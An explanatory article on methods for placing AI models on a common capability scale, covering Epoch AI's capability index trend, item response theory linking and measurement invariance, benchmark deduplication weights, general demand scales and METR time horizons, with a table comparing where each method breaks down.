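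The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, it had risen by about 6 points a year. Extending the trend since September 2024 gives 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the top of that range, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

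Two models at the edge of the range may be an early sign of faster progress, but they aren't enough to establish it. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data in which progress was steady, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the model. In June, the news site ProPakistani (2026) reported Claude Fable 5's score as 161, about 1.5 points below the figure in the table. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date of the data.

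Converting an ECI score back into expected benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does with a chart, often helps. GPT-6 Astra's first ECI score was 166, about 19 points above Grok 4's. On a benchmark where Grok 4 would score 50%, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to score about 82% if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope and 98% if it had ARC-AGI's.

### Limits that Ho and colleagues acknowledge

*One number can't describe every ability.* Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. More recently, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave separate indexes for two fields. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167.

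The method uses each benchmark's average score because results for single questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions without adding evidence. An average can also hide faulty questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every question, which would let evaluators check whether each one separates stronger models from weaker ones.

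The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet done well on them. Flaws in the benchmarks, including errors in the answers and differences in harness, also affect the index. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

They also find it hard to say what a given capability score means. A forum post, *General capability*, takes this further by comparing the ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. A rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same gain in ability as one from 150 to 160. Steady progress of 14 points a year on the ECI might therefore speed up or slow down on another reasonable scale.

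### A link that depends on one model

Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Not taken |
| B | Not taken | 30% |
| C | 50% | 70% |

A and B share no test, so the comparison has to go through C.

1. On test 1, A's log odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and C's are 0. A is 1.39 units above C.
2. On test 2, C's log odds are 0.85 and B's are −0.85. C is 1.69 units above B (the sum is 1.70 with rounded figures).
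3. A is therefore 1.39 + 1.69 = 3.08 units above B.

Suppose that C's developer had trained it on tasks like those in test 2, and that C would have scored 50% on that test without that training. With that score, C would be only 0.85 units above B, and A would be 2.23 units above B. C's training has therefore lowered B's estimated ability relative to A's by 0.85 units, though neither A nor B has changed.

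The error also affects predictions. The fitted scale predicts that B would get about 16% on test 1, but without C's practice it would predict 30%.

A second shared model without that practice, scoring 50% on both tests, would halve the error and give a lead of about 2.66. More shared models help only if most of them haven't had the practice. If A, B and C had all gained equally from practice on test 2's tasks, there would be no error, because the gain would make test 2 look easier for everyone.

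This can distort trends. Suppose test 2 is an old public benchmark, B is a model from its early days, and A is a new model that took only the newer test 1. The models that took both tests have probably practised more for the old one, which makes it look too easy. The scale then rates the old models too low and exaggerates progress. A scale that covers many years depends on a chain of such links, and errors in the same direction add up.

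### Measurement invariance

The trouble with model C is a failure of measurement invariance, which means that systems of equal ability have the same expected score on an item, whatever their training. Sühr and colleagues give a stricter definition. If *X* is the score, ξ the ability and *g* the group a test-taker belongs to, then

*F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ),

where *F* is the distribution of scores. Once you know the ability, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the score. In the example, the groups are models with and without practice. At C's level of ability, one group gets 70% on test 2 and the other gets 50%, assuming that the practice didn't also raise the ability that the scale is meant to measure.

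Preparation can differ more among models than among people who take the same exam, because developers can give a model millions of practice problems in one format and none in another. Different items can then be hard for two models with the same overall ability, so no single set of item difficulties fits both.

An evaluator can check for this by estimating the difficulties separately from different groups of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) did so for MMLU's 14,042 questions, using two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. The high correlation shows that the estimates are precise, but it's weak evidence of invariance. The 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so both groups probably contained close relatives with much the same training. Splitting the models by developer or training date would be a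 stricter test. A question whose relative difficulty changed between those groups would be a poor choice for linking.

Preparing models equally before a test should also help put their results on one scale. Zhang and colleagues found that after equal preparation, a single factor accounted for most of the differences between models.

### Conditions under which IRT becomes unreliable

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumptions behind such scales on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. A general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark described the results better than a general ability alone. Answers to some questions were also more correlated than the models' abilities could explain, so those questions gave less independent evidence than their number suggests. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals,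 which makes results look more certain than they are.

AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of questions, while exams for people usually have many test-takers and fewer questions. The models' abilities may also form clusters, with several leading models close together and a long tail of weak ones. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four fitting methods using simulations, where the true abilities are known. The simulations are based on six real benchmarks and cover 18,000 sets of conditions.

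The classical methods sometimes couldn't finish on large benchmarks. Methods that could finish sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates for single questions when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. IRT is therefore safest with many varied models, and a successful fit doesn't prove that the results are right. To check this, an evaluator can simulate data of the same size and shape and see whether the method recovers the known ranking.

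These simulations used single questions, so they don't directly show how reliable the ECI is, but the ECI also relies on a limited number of often closely related models.

### Repeated benchmarks and uneven reporting

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, deal with the problem of a benchmark that counts twice. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, so about 90% of the table was empty. Their equating step fits a curve to each benchmark,

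expected score = Φ(*a* · (θ − *b*)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which has nearly the same shape as Ho and colleagues' σ. They then reduce the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions. A computer converts each description into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the others, and each benchmark gets a weight of

1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself).

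A benchmark that is not similar to any other has a sum of 1 and a weight of 1. If someone lists it twice, each copy has a sum of 2 and a weight of ½, so the two together count as one benchmark.

When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with these weights and 1.95 places with equal weights. But the weights hardly affected how well the method predicted rankings on benchmarks it hadn't used. Using all the suitable benchmarks instead of a selection of ten helped more. In their stricter test, this raised the average rank correlation with the held-out benchmarks from 0.804 to 0.839 with the new weights and 0.840 with equal weights. A simpler statistical method did slightly better, at 0.849.

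The weights therefore keep duplicate benchmarks from counting twice but don't improve predictions. They can even skew results when developers report different benchmarks. If a model has a score on only one of two near-identical tests, that kind of task counts for half as much as intended for that model. Lin and Lin fix this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks reported for it.

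Their scale still depends on scores that developers chose to publish. Weighting can't recover a bad result that a developer left out, and a benchmark's description doesn't show which models were trained for the benchmark.

### Rating what each item demands

In all the methods so far, an item's difficulty depends on which models took it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each item against fixed written descriptions, using 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume (how much work an item contains) and atypicality (how unusual the item is).

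A puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the descriptions, so rating takes little human work. Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's ratings, rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and then used 15 models' results on those items to estimate each model's level on every scale.

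If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics exam, doesn't explain failures in this way or show which questions the model is likely to miss.

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program on a model's past results. The program takes an item's ratings and estimates the chance that the model will succeed. Its estimates were better than those of programs that worked from the item's text. The advantage was greatest for predictions about tasks and benchmarks the program hadn't seen, which are the most useful kind for a buyer with a new task.

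Adding a new model doesn't change the scale, which is an advantage over the ECI. But fixed ratings don't correct for differences in how models were trained. The atypicality scale accounts for common items being more likely to be familiar, yet an item can be rare in general and still resemble thousands of practice problems that one developer generated. The ratings also depend on the model that applies them, and a task may need something that none of the 18 scales covers.

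### Human time as the unit

METR's time horizon uses a unit that people already understand. METR estimates how long skilled people take on each task, runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's chance of success is one half. The curve has the same form as the IRT formula:

chance of success = σ(β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

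where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's horizon and β is the slope. Difficulty is the logarithm of human time, which is fixed before any agent takes the test.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7 (both invented). It succeeds on half the tasks that take a person four hours, and on 80% of those that take about one hour. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs dependable results. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent can work, and the agent may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

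METR has cautioned that its tasks are mostly in software and are tidier than much real work, and that horizons can differ greatly between fields. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some tasks that take a person a long time, such as copying a long table by hand, are easy for a program. The tasks changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1, so a trend that combines results from both without linking their scales would probably look too steep.

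Costa's audit found horizons for 26 systems, all closed, and for none of the 35 open-weight systems it covered, whose weights anyone can download. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This agreement is some convergent evidence for both measures, but much of it may just reflect newer models doing better on almost everything.

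### Which scale to use

| Method | What it assumes | Data it needs | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRT on single items | Items keep the same relative difficulty for every system | Results on every item for many varied systems | Few or closely related systems, or uneven practice |
| ECI | One number describes general capability | Average scores on overlapping benchmarks | Specialised models, or practised models as links |
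| *Balance of Benchmarks* | Similar descriptions mean similar tests | Reported scores and descriptions | Selective reporting or misleading descriptions |
| General demand scales | The 18 scales cover what a task needs | Rated items and each system's results on them | Unlisted demands, or practice that the ratings miss |
| Time horizon | Human time tracks difficulty for AI | Human times and repeated runs of the agent | Other kinds of work, or a change of tasks |

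The best evidence for a ranking is still a set of tests that every system took under the same conditions. Without one, the ECI is a reasonable substitute for models whose scores are far apart. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than a point apart and their intervals almost coincide, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. *Balance of Benchmarks* is better suited to a large collection of reported scores with many near-duplicates.

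Both the ECI and the time horizon are worth checking for a *trend*, because the ECI covers many more models and the time horizon has a unit that is easier to interpret. An evaluator should take all the scores from one release of the data and test whether the trend holds without the benchmarks that developers are most likely to have trained for.

General demand scales suit predictions about new tasks because they start from what a task requires. The evaluator should still try the system on a sample of the real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.
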